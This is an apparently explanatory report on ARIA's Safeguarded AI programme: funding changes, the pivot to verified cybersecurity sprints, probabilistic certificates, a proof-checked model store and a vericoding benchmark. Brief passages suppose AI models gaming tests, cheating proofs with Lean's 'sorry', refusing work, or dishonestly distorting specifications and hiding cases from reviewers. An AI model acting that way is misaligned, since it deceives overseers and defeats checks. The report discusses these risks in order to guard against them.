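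| Area and phase | Budget | Recipients | What happened | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year, then an estimated £1.9m | 10 to 16 awards at first | Went ahead | ARIA, April 2024 |
| Applications, Phase 1 | £5.4m | About 10 teams | Went ahead | ARIA, August 2024 |
| Applications, Phase 2 | £8.4m | 2 to 4 teams | Dropped in 2026 | ARIA, August 2024 |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams | Went ahead | ARIA, February 2025 |
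| Sociotechnical work, Phase 1 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 teams | Went ahead | Innovate UK Business Connect |
| Machine learning, Phase 1 | £1m | Up to 5 teams | Went ahead | ARIA, April 2025 |
| Machine learning, Phase 2 | £18m | One nonprofit | Cancelled in 2025 | ARIA, April 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | 3 to 6 teams of builders, one team of attackers | £22m for eight projects | ARIA, May 2026; ARIA |

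Adding up the column would count some money twice, because ARIA moved funds between areas. In May 2026 ARIA reported that it had moved the £18m for machine learning to tooling, the new name for scaffolding. The programme's overall figure stayed at £59m. The applications call gives two figures for its second phase, £8.4m in the summary and £8.2m further on.

The eight cybersecurity projects received more than the call had offered. ARIA had planned to pay £2.5m to £3.5m to each team of builders and £2m to £3m to a red team that would attack what they built. The awards total £22m, an average of £2.75m per project and more than two and a half times the budget of the abandoned second phase for applications.

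### The machine-learning body that ARIA cancelled

The early changes were modest. Dalrymple had planned to leave applications until last, but critics of the first draft worried that the tools might not suit real users. He moved the applications call up to second, so that people who knew the industries could influence the tools early. A later version of the thesis moved the sociotechnical work out of the machine-learning area, because ARIA wanted several academic groups to do it in the open. That version also added a section on international cooperation, with ideas such as joint funding and shared working groups.

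Machine learning was the largest single commitment, at £18m of the £59m. The money would go to one UK nonprofit with a board whose sole mission was to ensure the technology served humanity. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated nonprofit but could not run the work themselves. ARIA also required applicants to find conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. Up to five teams shared £1m to spend three and a half months on their proposals, and could discuss them with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. ARIA warned in its call for proposals that it might fund nobody.

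The deadline for full proposals was 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the process. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, which tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills that the nonprofit was supposed to develop.

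Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would choose no team, but he hadn't considered calling off the competition. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision in a call. A research council would probably have needed several committees for this. The quick decision was hard on applicants, who had spent months designing an institution that nobody would now fund.

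Dalrymple wanted to use the freed money to make the open toolkit more ambitious. It had been aimed mainly at control systems for physical equipment, and he extended its scope to software, hardware and the auditing of AI research. He also thought AI companies would adopt it for training. A model that learns to write code by passing tests can succeed by handling only the cases tested, which is much harder if it has to supply a proof. Training with the toolkit should also make models better at using it.

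His candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, and many of those links now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

### A change of director and a new thesis

In January 2026 Dalrymple told the Guardian that nobody can assume advanced AI systems are reliable. Mint quoted him as saying that the science needed to make them reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. This was a significant concession, because his programme's founding thesis had set out a route to that science. It fits with his decision two months earlier to favour projects that could have an effect sooner.

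ARIA then dropped the second applications phase, which would have produced working products for physical industries. The Phase 1 projects would run to completion, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of the best teams. One Phase 1 team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate. ARIA moved the main focus of its applications work to cybersecurity.

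Dalrymple then stepped down to become technical advisor, and Ammann succeeded him as programme director. She had worked on the programme since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it alongside him. By then the agency also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme on verified vehicle software. The tooling teams' contracts did not change.

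Ammann's thesis of May 2026 set out the new direction in full. It also renumbered the areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in ARIA's older documents and applications in the newer ones.

| | Thesis of 2024 | Thesis of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Dalrymple | Ammann |
| Main aim | Show that gatekeepers work and build global consensus around them | Make society more resilient with AI-assisted modelling and proof |
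| AI that writes models and proofs | Specialized systems from one secure nonprofit | General-purpose models from AI companies |
| Technical Areas | Scaffolding, machine learning, applications | Tooling, applications |
| First demonstration | A physical system such as a power grid | Security-critical software and hardware |
| Wider effect | Leading players agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees | Others build on an open toolkit after the programme ends |

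ARIA says it adopted the new thesis because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely". "Societal resilience" here means making the systems that people depend on harder to break, no matter who controls powerful AI. This work can go ahead without the agreement of any AI company or foreign government. A British water company that installs a verified firewall, for example, benefits even if no other country follows ARIA's plan.

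The new aim is also narrower. A gatekeeper would have restrained the powerful AI itself, whereas a hardened firewall only limits some of the damage that such an AI, or a person using it, can do. Some of the new money also goes toward containing AI agents. Even complete success in verified software would prevent only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, by the estimate in ARIA's cybersecurity call. The rest comes from phishing, other ways of deceiving people, and tampering with suppliers. ARIA still values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide, so the narrower aim could easily justify £22m.

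### What ARIA falsified and what it left untested

When ARIA dropped the second applications phase, it wrote that progress in AI had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology has both helpful and harmful uses.) The 2024 plan depended on this hypothesis, because gatekeepers don't protect the public from AI that people can get without them. In the announcement, ARIA doesn't name the model or release that led it to this conclusion.

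Even if ARIA is right about this, it doesn't quite justify dropping the phase. Open access to dangerous AI makes gatekeepers less able to protect the whole world, but a power grid operator could still want a controller with proven limits on its risk. The 2024 thesis made this commercial case, and the 2026 thesis still lists power grids and supply chains among later targets. The better argument for dropping the phase is the lack of time. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that results come faster in information technology, and a programme that ends in 2027 can't wait long for a grid operator to try something new.

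The three doubts that the original areas were meant to refute are a separate matter, and ARIA has not settled any of them.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before anyone could test whether provably safe controllers can compete with ordinary ones. It relied instead on a forecast that general models will soon have the necessary skills. Dalrymple's evidence for the forecast concerns software research and development. It supports his expectation that AI will write proofs and code, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can build a sound model of an electricity grid, or train a provably safe controller that outperforms its rivals. Still, cancelling was a reasonable use of public money, because a new nonprofit would have needed time to recruit, and commercial models could well have overtaken its work within the two years available.

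The cancellation also removed a safeguard. ARIA had considered the machine-learning work dangerous enough to require exceptional security and a board bound to the public interest. It now expects many of the same capabilities to appear in the products of AI companies, which don't have to meet those conditions. If ARIA was right to worry about misuse, the risk remains, and the programme no longer has any control over it.

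ARIA also never found out whether anyone in those industries would adopt a guaranteed system, because installing one at a customer's site was a task for Phase 2. In Phase 1, applicants studied customers' needs, collected data and drafted models by hand.

The cybersecurity projects will test adoption in another field, one the programme had earlier set aside. In its 2024 applications call, ARIA described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper. It declined to fund such work because the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. The 2026 call partly meets this objection by focusing on scale. It was already known that a team could verify a small microkernel over several years, but nobody had shown that teams of two to four people with AI could do the same for production software in a few months.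 The experiment is worthwhile, but success would tell us little about power grids, because software needs only a very simple world model.

The tooling teams are still working on whether safety can be specified in the real world. The budget for their area has grown, but they have lost the Phase 2 teams that would have tried the tools on physical systems. ARIA's judgement about consensus is also untested, in a sense, because ARIA concluded that consensus had become less likely before any of the demonstrations that were supposed to produce it had taken place. Ammann still has a weaker hope that working examples will gradually change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers believe they can achieve.

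### Due by the end of 2027

The programme closes at the end of 2027. By then the theory teams should have delivered a reference definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. Under ARIA's April 2025 schedule, they were to give the full document to the software teams in September 2026. The software teams were to finish in August or September 2027 if they passed a review after their first twelve months. The cybersecurity projects run until the end of November 2027.

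The same schedule included a commitment to deliver deployable products or real pilots in two to four industries by the end of 2027. That commitment lapsed with the second applications phase. ARIA is considering another applications call in 2027, but teams chosen then would have less than a year to work unless ARIA extends the programme.

It is also unclear who will maintain the open-source toolkit, and Ammann lists this among the programme's unanswered questions. Under ARIA's schedule, the software teams would have handed their code to the machine-learning nonprofit for maintenance, but that nonprofit will not be created. Proof-checking software needs maintenance for as long as anyone relies on it, so the lasting value of the money spent on the tools depends on finding another maintainer.

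Her list also includes whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker can't help if the model refuses to work, or if it subtly distorts the specifications it helps people write. ARIA now relies on commercial models for the work its own nonprofit would have done, so the programme depends more on how well the companies that make those models align them.

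## What ARIA's teams are building and what they have delivered

Some of ARIA's teams are building the open toolkit, which AI agents would use to write models, specifications and proofs for people to review. Others are trying out AI-assisted proof on practical problems, first in physical industries and now in cybersecurity. So far the teams have delivered mostly groundwork. Most of the results are due in 2027, and ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit.

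### A common language for models

ARIA's theory teams are meant to define one underlying language in which people and AI systems can express and combine the different mathematical languages engineers use. An engineer might write differential equations for an electrical circuit, a Markov process for a machine that breaks down at random, and a Petri net, a diagram of tokens moving between places, for goods passing through a factory. Describing a power grid run by a neural network requires several of these at once.

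The teams start from the existing mathematics of each field and should produce a single document that defines world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. ARIA describes the document as dissertation-length. For each of these objects, it must give a syntax (the rules for writing one down) and a semantics (its mathematical meaning).

The programme is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. Its basic operation, composition, combines an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C into an arrow from A to C. Models of real systems can fit together in a similar way. Suppose one model guarantees that a hospital with at most 100 patients orders at most 120 boxes of a drug per day, and another guarantees that the warehouse never runs out if daily orders stay at or below 120 boxes. Then the warehouse never runs out if the hospital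 has at most 100 patients, and nobody has to analyse the combined system from scratch.

Guarantees are harder to combine when they are probabilistic. If two guarantees each fail on at most 1% of days, the combined guarantee holds on at least 98% of days. With 50 such guarantees, the same reasoning shows only that the combined guarantee holds on at least 50% of days. The true figure may be much higher, but modellers need a theorem to establish when they can claim it. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA therefore asks for a library of results about composition as well as the language itself.

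The language should also cover systems with infinitely many states, and models that give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. ARIA compares the project to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which led to the SQL databases that most organizations now use. Codd's model spread because one simple structure, the table, suited a great deal of business data, but it isn't obvious that an equally simple structure exists for grids, drug trials and computer chips. When Dalrymple widened the toolkit's scope in late 2025, he told ARIA (2025) that he also wanted it to help with auditing groups of AI agents and with "more informal knowledge", which is even harder to put into a formal language.

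ARIA has funded 22 theory projects. Judging by their titles, they fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Project leaders |
|---|---|
| Diagrams, categories and composition | Fabio Zanasi (University College London), Pawel Sobocinski (Tallinn), David Jaz Myers (Topos Research UK), Nicola Gambino (Manchester), Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs (Glasgow Lab for AI Verification), Matteo Capucci and David Corfield (independent) |
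| Probability and measurement | Sam Staton (Oxford), Radu Calinescu (York), Filippo Bonchi (Pisa), Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard (Kent) |
| Systems with many parts acting at once | Nobuko Yoshida (Oxford), Alexandra Silva (University College London and Cornell), Alex Kavvos (Bristol), Amar Hadzihasanovic (Tallinn) |
| Machine learning | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey (Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde), Stefano Gogioso (Hashberg), Vanessa Kosoy (ALTER) |
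| Certificates | Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Mirco Giacobbe (Birmingham) |
| Representing models | Ohad Kammar (Edinburgh), Fernando Rosas (Sussex) |

The three Oxford projects alone received over £1m, according to the University of Oxford. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists at least seven of the 22 projects as "closed" and at least eleven as "active". ARIA had always planned to spend less on theory after the first year, so a closed project hasn't necessarily failed. But it hasn't necessarily contributed to the common document either, and the software teams need that document. The 22 groups have different mathematical tastes and could easily produce good theories that don't fit together.

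### A certificate for a system that behaves randomly

The work on certificates is easier to judge than the common language, because a small example shows what a certificate does. Imagine that a tank of chemicals is six degrees above its safe range. In the model, a cooling system lowers the temperature by one degree each minute with probability 0.8; otherwise, the temperature rises by one degree. The tank bursts if it reaches twelve degrees above the safe range. Its operator wants to know how long cooling will take and how likely the tank is to burst first.

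A Lyapunov function won't help, because it has to fall with every possible move and this temperature sometimes goes up. A supermartingale only has to avoid rising on average. Write x for the number of degrees above the safe range, and try the simplest candidate, V(x) = x. One minute later its expected value is

0.8(x − 1) + 0.2(x + 1) = x − 0.6.

So V falls by 0.6 per minute on average. If we ignore the danger of bursting, the tank will take 6 / 0.6 = 10 minutes on average to reach the safe range.

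For the risk of bursting there is a general theorem about any quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches some level is at most its starting value divided by that level. With V this gives 6 / 12, or 50%, which is true but useless. A better candidate is W(x) = 4^(x − 12), which equals 1 at the bursting point. A one-degree fall divides W by 4 and a one-degree rise multiplies it by 4, so its expected value a minute later is

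0.8 × W(x)/4 + 0.2 × 4W(x) = 0.2W(x) + 0.8W(x) = W(x).

W therefore never rises on average, so the chance of bursting is at most W(6) = 1/4,096, or about 0.024%. The exact chance is 1 in 4,097. V and W are both valid certificates, but W gives a bound about 2,000 times tighter. Finding W took some ingenuity, but checking it takes one short calculation at each of the eleven temperatures between the safe range and the bursting point.

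The bound depends on the 0.2 being accurate. If the temperature really rises with probability 0.3, the true chance of bursting is about 1 in 162, or 25 times what the operator believed. To allow for this, the model could include every probability from 0.2 to 0.3. W fails the check for that model, because it rises on average whenever the probability is above 0.2. But (7/3)^(x − 12) passes across the entire range, and proves a bound of about 1 in 161. This bound is less precise, but it holds wherever in the range the true probability lies. This is why ARIA wants its language to handle ranges of probabilities.

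For most real systems, nobody can guess a formula like W, so researchers train a neural network to serve as the certificate, as they do with Lyapunov functions. There are too many states to check one at a time, so a solver searches for a state from which the network's output would rise on average. Researchers add any counterexample it finds to the training data. Once the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid, regardless of the network's internal structure.

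ARIA's thesis mentions "reach-avoid" supermartingales, which deal with both of the operator's concerns, reaching a safe region and avoiding a dangerous one. Giacobbe's project at Birmingham is on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a language for requirements about sequences of events. One such requirement is "Whenever the tank overheats, it later cools down," which must hold after every new fault. Abate's project at Oxford aims to formally certify AI agents that act in the world.

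### A store that can refuse a change

ARIA also wants the toolkit to include a database of models, specifications, programs and proofs. Programmers normally keep these as text files, but the database would store them as structured objects, with explicit links from each part of a program or theorem to the parts it depends on. AI agents would query the database and submit proposed changes, with proofs where the rules require them. For each change, they would get back either an updated model or an explanation of which rule the change broke.

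Suppose one agent raises the maximum temperature of a pipe in a plant model from 50 to 60 degrees, while another adds a proof that a valve is safe. The proof assumes that the pipe never exceeds 50 degrees. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, and the two edits are in different files, so it would merge them without a warning. ARIA's store could require a proof with every change to the model that the valve remains safe, and would then reject the new temperature until somebody supplied one.

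ARIA compares this to the constraints in ordinary databases, which can, for example, stop a bank balance from going below zero. The plan is for the store to check only what a change affects, because rechecking a huge model after every edit would be too slow. It would also keep certificates next to the models they certify, along with counterexamples from failed attempts so that the next agent doesn't repeat them.

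Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and synchronize later, so that many agents can explore different proofs at once. These two features make the design's promises about trust harder to keep. A theorem that one agent proves stays true of the model in that agent's copy, but the shared model may have changed by the time the copies merge. Users will need to know exactly which version of a model each theorem is about.

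The other feature is speed, which ARIA wants to achieve by running many checks in parallel, close to the AI models that generate the proofs, instead of waiting for a single kernel. A checker like that will probably be bigger than a traditional kernel, and even Lean's small kernel turned out to have a serious bug this year. ARIA seems aware of this risk, because its cybersecurity call invites teams to verify proof checkers.

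The store is still a list of design goals in the thesis, and the software teams have until the second half of 2027 to finish it. The goals draw on databases, compilers, version control and proof assistants. These are all mature technologies, but nobody has yet shown that they work together at the speed and scale ARIA wants.

### Auditing a specification, and deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even if AI agents write the proofs, people still have to read the specifications, and the interface teams are working on tools to help them. People would describe what they want, perhaps in a conversation or a diagram. The tools would turn this into a formal specification and then help people check whether it matches what they meant.

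One way to audit a specification is to look for surprising cases. If a sorting specification left out the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input, a good auditing tool would show its author that a function that always returns an empty list passes. Most people would spot the mistake immediately, including many who could never have found it in the formula. ARIA also wants tools that record why an agent made a choice, direct reviewers to the decisions that most need human judgment, and raise an alarm if observations from a running system no longer fit the model.

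In these tools, the AI that drafts a specification may also choose which surprising cases to show, so an unreliable or dishonest model could leave out an important one. Using a separate model to search for these cases would help, provided that the two models don't miss the same ones.

Some choices in a specification aren't technical. For example, a grid operator has to decide what probability of a blackout is acceptable, and the people who would lose power may disagree. ARIA funds social scientists to study how the people affected could deliberate over such limits, and how to combine their preferences into one number for the specification.

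The method of combining each party's benefits can decide the outcome, and a proof assistant cannot determine which method is right. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a loose limit on risk is worth 9 to the operator and 1 to the households, while a strict limit is worth 5 to the operator and 4 to the households. Adding the benefits favours the loose limit, by 10 to 9. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, multiplies them and favours the strict limit, by 20 to 9.

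The same teams also have to work out how a proof can be useful to people who didn't produce it. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs to know that it applies to the machine on sale and not to an earlier version. The manufacturer may also want to keep its design secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing the underlying data, might help. According to ARIA's thesis, adapting such methods to the programme will take further research.

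### What the first application teams produced

Nine teams took part in the first phase of ARIA's original applications work, which was meant to prepare for guaranteed systems in particular industries.

SAILS, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, is the best documented of ARIA's teams. It interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how those chains work. According to ARIA, the team also built a library of supply-chain processes, identified and validated the most promising uses for guaranteed AI, and began working with industrial partners to build and test products.

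This answers part of the critics' case. Andrew Dickson doubted that anyone could model the physical world well enough for proofs to matter, but a supply chain is a physical system that can be modelled in useful detail without biology or particle physics. So far, the team has produced research into customers' needs and a set of models. ARIA doesn't report a certified controller or measurements of how often the models' assumptions hold in a working supply chain, and without those measurements nobody can tell whether the models are sound.

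Two other projects come from Oxford, and the university's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes their plans. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker's team works on AI that automates business processes. The team uses PRISM, software that calculates how likely a given outcome is in a probabilistic model. For example, if an automated clerk wrongly returns 10% of insurance claims each time it handles them, and the errors are independent, one claim in 1,000 will come back at least three times. The team planned to turn this sort of analysis into a standard way to test automated processes against safety benchmarks.

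Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster's project, SAGEflex, is about the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that will connect to Britain's power grid. No central controller could easily manage them all, so the researchers want each device to learn to make its own decisions in cooperation with the others. The danger is that they all make the same decision. A million car chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each would add 7 gigawatts of demand if they all switched on at once when electricity was cheap. Morstyn says the lack of rigorous safeguards is the main thing stopping the industry from adopting this kind of AI. His team promised safety specifications, a series of test problems of increasing difficulty and a software platform. These would help people design and test controllers, but would not provide guarantees about any particular controller.

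ARIA has dropped the second phase, but the interviews and models may still be useful to whoever tries next if the teams publish them.

### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

The new projects have a much more concrete task. Each team must build or harden an important piece of software, prove that it has certain security properties, and then let professional attackers try to break it.

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann explains why she thinks this work is urgent. AI models have become very good at finding security holes. ARIA cites 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and one that survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch holes, but Ammann points out that the models help attackers about as much. Defenders also have to install each patch without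 disrupting systems that can't stop running, which gives attackers time. A proof can remove a whole class of holes at once.

The call for proposals goes further, claiming that if a program's behaviour provably stays within its specification, there is "nothing left for the attacker to find". This holds only for attacks that the specification and the threat model cover. The call excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use.

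A sprint has three stages:

1. For six weeks, a "blue team" of typically two to four people builds the software and proves it correct against a declared specification and threat model.
2. For one week, an independent "red team" attacks it. The attackers have been able to watch the blue team's work throughout the previous six weeks. They report everything they tried, and supply a reproducible demonstration of any attack that worked.
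3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on a harder target with ARIA.

Because the sprints are short, ARIA can raise its demands as AI improves. About seven sprints, plus some breaks, fit between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. On that timetable, the red team first attacks on 13 October and the first sprint ends on 27 October, so no team was due to have a result by the beginning of October.

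ARIA has chosen eight projects and mentions two of their aims, containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call contains worked examples of suitable targets, which show in more detail what ARIA considers worth proving.

One example is an SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to remote computers. The attacker has no password and can send any data. A blue team would start with the code that reads incoming messages and decides whether to let a user in. It could then add the code that lets one connection carry several sessions, and finally build a complete replacement for existing servers. The call requires the proof to cover how the program handles interruptions and simultaneous events. It cites regreSSHion, a flaw from 2024, to show that a single bug in such a server can give an attacker control of the machine.

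Another example is the control software for a private network based on WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between devices. The control software decides which devices may connect to each other. Its specification is, roughly, that a device can find and reach another only if the organization's policy allows it. To prove this, a team shows that it is true at the start and remains true after every event, whether a new device joins, keys change or the policy changes.

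Removing a device is the difficult case. Suppose a company cancels a stolen laptop's access while one of its servers has lost contact with the control software. The server will keep accepting the laptop until it receives the update. A proof that the control software computes the right list of permitted devices would still be correct, but only a proof about which machines can actually connect would protect the company. The team has to decide which of the two to prove. ARIA's threat model lists this kind of stale access among the things an attacker would try.

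### How ARIA will judge the results

The call lists nine things ARIA will consider. Four concern the claim itself: how complete the specification is, how realistic the threat model is, how much a machine can check, and how clearly the team states what it left unproved. Three concern usefulness: whether the software protects something important, runs fast enough and has a believable route to adoption. The other two are how the software stands up to attack and whether AI let the team do substantially more than it otherwise could have.

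None of these has a numerical threshold, so the assessment depends on the judgement of the programme team, which also helps to choose the targets. This makes the red team's reports especially important. A successful attack would reveal a gap in the specification, an unrealistic threat model or a fault in the trusted computing base, none of which a proof checker can find. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the red team has only a week and real attackers have no time limit.

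The red team may also be overstretched. ARIA budgeted at most £3m for it and expected it to handle three to five blue teams at a time. With five teams and seven sprints, that comes to about £86,000 per attack. If all eight projects are blue teams and the budget hasn't grown, it falls to about £54,000. Each blue team can spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing alone. AI now does much of the work of finding holes, so a red team with so much less to spend may miss some that a well-funded attacker would find.

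Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to check some of the results. Teams may keep ownership of the software, but if a team hasn't taken steps to commercialize or deploy it within a year of the project's end, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. A proof about a program normally refers to the program's code, so people who can't see the code may not be able to rerun the proof.

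### How much work AI has to do

The cost of seL4 gives a rough idea of how ambitious the sprints are. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so two people working at that project's pace of about 344 lines per person-year would get through

344 × 2 × 6/52 ≈ 80 lines,

and four people would manage about 160. That might be enough for a single function in an SSH server. Even over the full fifteen months, four people would verify only about 1,700 lines.

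The table also includes the seL4 team's more optimistic estimate for a repeat, which leaves out the security proofs.

| Pace | Two people in six weeks | Four people in six weeks | Speed-up needed to verify 9,300 lines in one sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 as it happened | 80 lines | 160 lines | 59 to 117 times |
| seL4 team's estimate for a repeat | 270 lines | 540 lines | 17 to 35 times |

AI would have to make a small team between 17 and 117 times as productive for it to verify a system the size of seL4 in one sprint. The lower end is the fairer test, since today's teams start with decades of accumulated tools. They can also write new code to be easy to verify, which is usually much less work than proving things about old code. But ARIA warns that proof effort has tended to grow faster than system size, so a program ten times as large could need far more than ten times the work.

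The budget suggests that ARIA expects the extra productivity to come largely from computing. Seven sprints at £200,000 each would cost £1.4m in computing, about half of the average award of £2.75m. ARIA plans a workshop after the third sprint, around February 2027. By then each of the original teams should have attempted three targets, and the results will show whether they can take on larger programs as the models improve or spend most of their six weeks working out what to prove.

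More teams may join before then. ARIA is accepting another round of proposals until 31 October 2026 and will notify applicants on 30 November, so any new team would have a year at most.

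## Nonprofits that build verification tools

ARIA's programme closes in 2027, and the agency still has to find someone to maintain its toolkit. A handful of nonprofits specialize in this kind of work, building tools that many people in formal verification need but few have a reason to pay for, such as libraries of proved facts, editors for formal models and tests of what AI can prove. These tools take years of engineering and yield few of the original results that university scientists need to win grants. A company could employ the engineers, but it would struggle to profit from software that anyone may copy.

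In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick describe the same gap across all of science, arguing that even well-funded research centres struggle to assemble a team from several disciplines quickly and give it lasting engineering support. Gamick also says in Enduring Planet's *Breaking scientific barriers with a Focused Research Organization* that such projects don't suit venture capital.

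### A nonprofit with an end date

Their remedy is the focused research organization (FRO), the form that the Lean FRO takes. The idea came out of neuroscience, where Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and others had tried to start large brain-mapping projects and found little support for medium-sized teams. According to MIT, Rodriques described the new form in the last chapter of his 2019 PhD thesis. Two years later, Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that develops proposals for FROs and secures their funding. It has launched ten FROs in the United States and, with ARIA, two in Britain, according to the Manchester Times' *Convergent Research and ARIA Launch Two New UK Focused Research Organizations*. Convergent also screens proposals for danger, and its *About Focused Research Organizations* mentions three or four that it turned down for that reason.

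A focused research organization (FRO) has a fixed term, five years on average, and technical milestones that outsiders can measure. According to the University of Glasgow's *Focused Research Organisations*, it should end by leaving behind either something public, such as open data, or a new organization that continues the work. The Federation of American Scientists reports that donors promised $50 million for two of Convergent's early FROs. Split equally over five years, that would give each about $5 million a year.

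The fixed term of a focused research organization (FRO) suits projects that produce data better than projects that build proof software. A map of a mouse brain stays useful after its makers leave, but a new version of a proof assistant can break old proofs. An FRO that builds proof tools therefore needs to find a successor to maintain them before its money runs out.

### Atlas Computing's toolchain

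Atlas Computing started in October 2023 to build prototypes and a community around Dalrymple's plans for ARIA. It raised nearly $1 million, mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Protocol Labs. That would fund an FRO for less than three months on the budget above. Atlas's chief executive, Evan Miyazono, had led research at Protocol Labs, and its only other employee at first, Daniel Windham, had helped lead development of a systems-integration toolchain for DARPA.

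Miyazono wanted to make formal verification practical for ordinary engineers. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025), he argued that there are too few specialists in formal verification and that AI could soon make up for the shortage. An engineer would describe what a program must do, and AI tools would help her turn the description into a formal specification, write the program and prove it correct. She might never look at the code. Much of the work Atlas Computing promised was preparation for others who would build the tools, such as interface sketches, lists of requirements and product roadmaps. It also planned to educate funders and policymakers.

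Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, funded work on the specification step. Its page *Evan Miyazono* describes the product as an AI tool that would generate, review and validate formal specifications. *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, March 2025) says that Atlas had a grant for prototypes of this kind and would begin with English descriptions of cryptography.

Atlas Computing had changed its strategy by August 2025, when Miyazono announced in an update that he had become a research fellow at Convergent Research. He thought his verification projects made more sense at the scale of a focused research organization, and expected to continue many of them at Convergent. Atlas would now list important, neglected problems related to powerful AI and help specialists start on them. The update doesn't mention a release of the specification tool, so what Atlas had delivered by then seems to have been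 mostly designs and advocacy. Atlas still has a link to verification through Alexandre Rademaker, an affiliate who co-wrote *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an open-source computer science library for Lean.

### The vericoding benchmark

Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts, co-founded the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. The foundation wants to carry out Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan. In a job notice, BAIF describes its core idea as deploying verified code, written by AI and containing machine-learned knowledge, in place of untrustworthy neural networks.

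That plan depends on AI models being able to write verified code, and in 2025 the foundation measured how well they did. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the 12,504 specifications used for the headline results that ARIA cites. Eight of the 13 authors list BAIF as their affiliation and five, including Tegmark, list MIT.

The team took tasks from existing verification benchmarks, collections of ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library. They also wrote 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography needs. Where a source contained code and proofs, they replaced them with gaps for the models to fill. They then used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They used another model to check whether each translation was faithful, and inspected a random sample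 by hand. About 13% of the tasks failed the checks on compiling, formatting and quality.

In each trial, a model was given a specification and had to write the code and the proof. A script checked for known ways of cheating, such as the Lean keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. If the proof failed, the model was given the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts, or ten on the large-number tasks. The team spent about $25,000 on access to models.

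| | Dafny | Verus (Rust) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications gathered | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Left after checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The headline figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Because a proof checker can identify the correct answers, a user could run all nine models and keep whichever answer passes. She would have to pay for all nine, however, and would solve considerably fewer tasks with only one.

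Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The model mainly adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, it has to choose more of the steps itself. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it works on real Rust code, where integers have a fixed size. A signed 8-bit integer can't exceed 127, for example, so a Verus proof has to rule out sums like 100 + 100 in that type. Dafny's default integers have no size limit. Verus is also newer, and models have been trained on less of it.

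Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean scored lowest, at 27%, because models had learned it mostly from mathematics, with few examples of verified programs. The choice of tasks also explains some of the gap. One group of NumPy tasks used a Lean feature so new that the models solved only 7.6% of them, compared with 78% of the corresponding Dafny tasks. Without that group, Lean's score would be about 33%. The team also left 4,006 easier Lean tasks with weaker specifications out of the headline score, and including them would have raised it to about 36%. The ranking of the three languages is clear, but 27% is a poor measure of how hard Lean is in general.

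### From an English sentence to checked code

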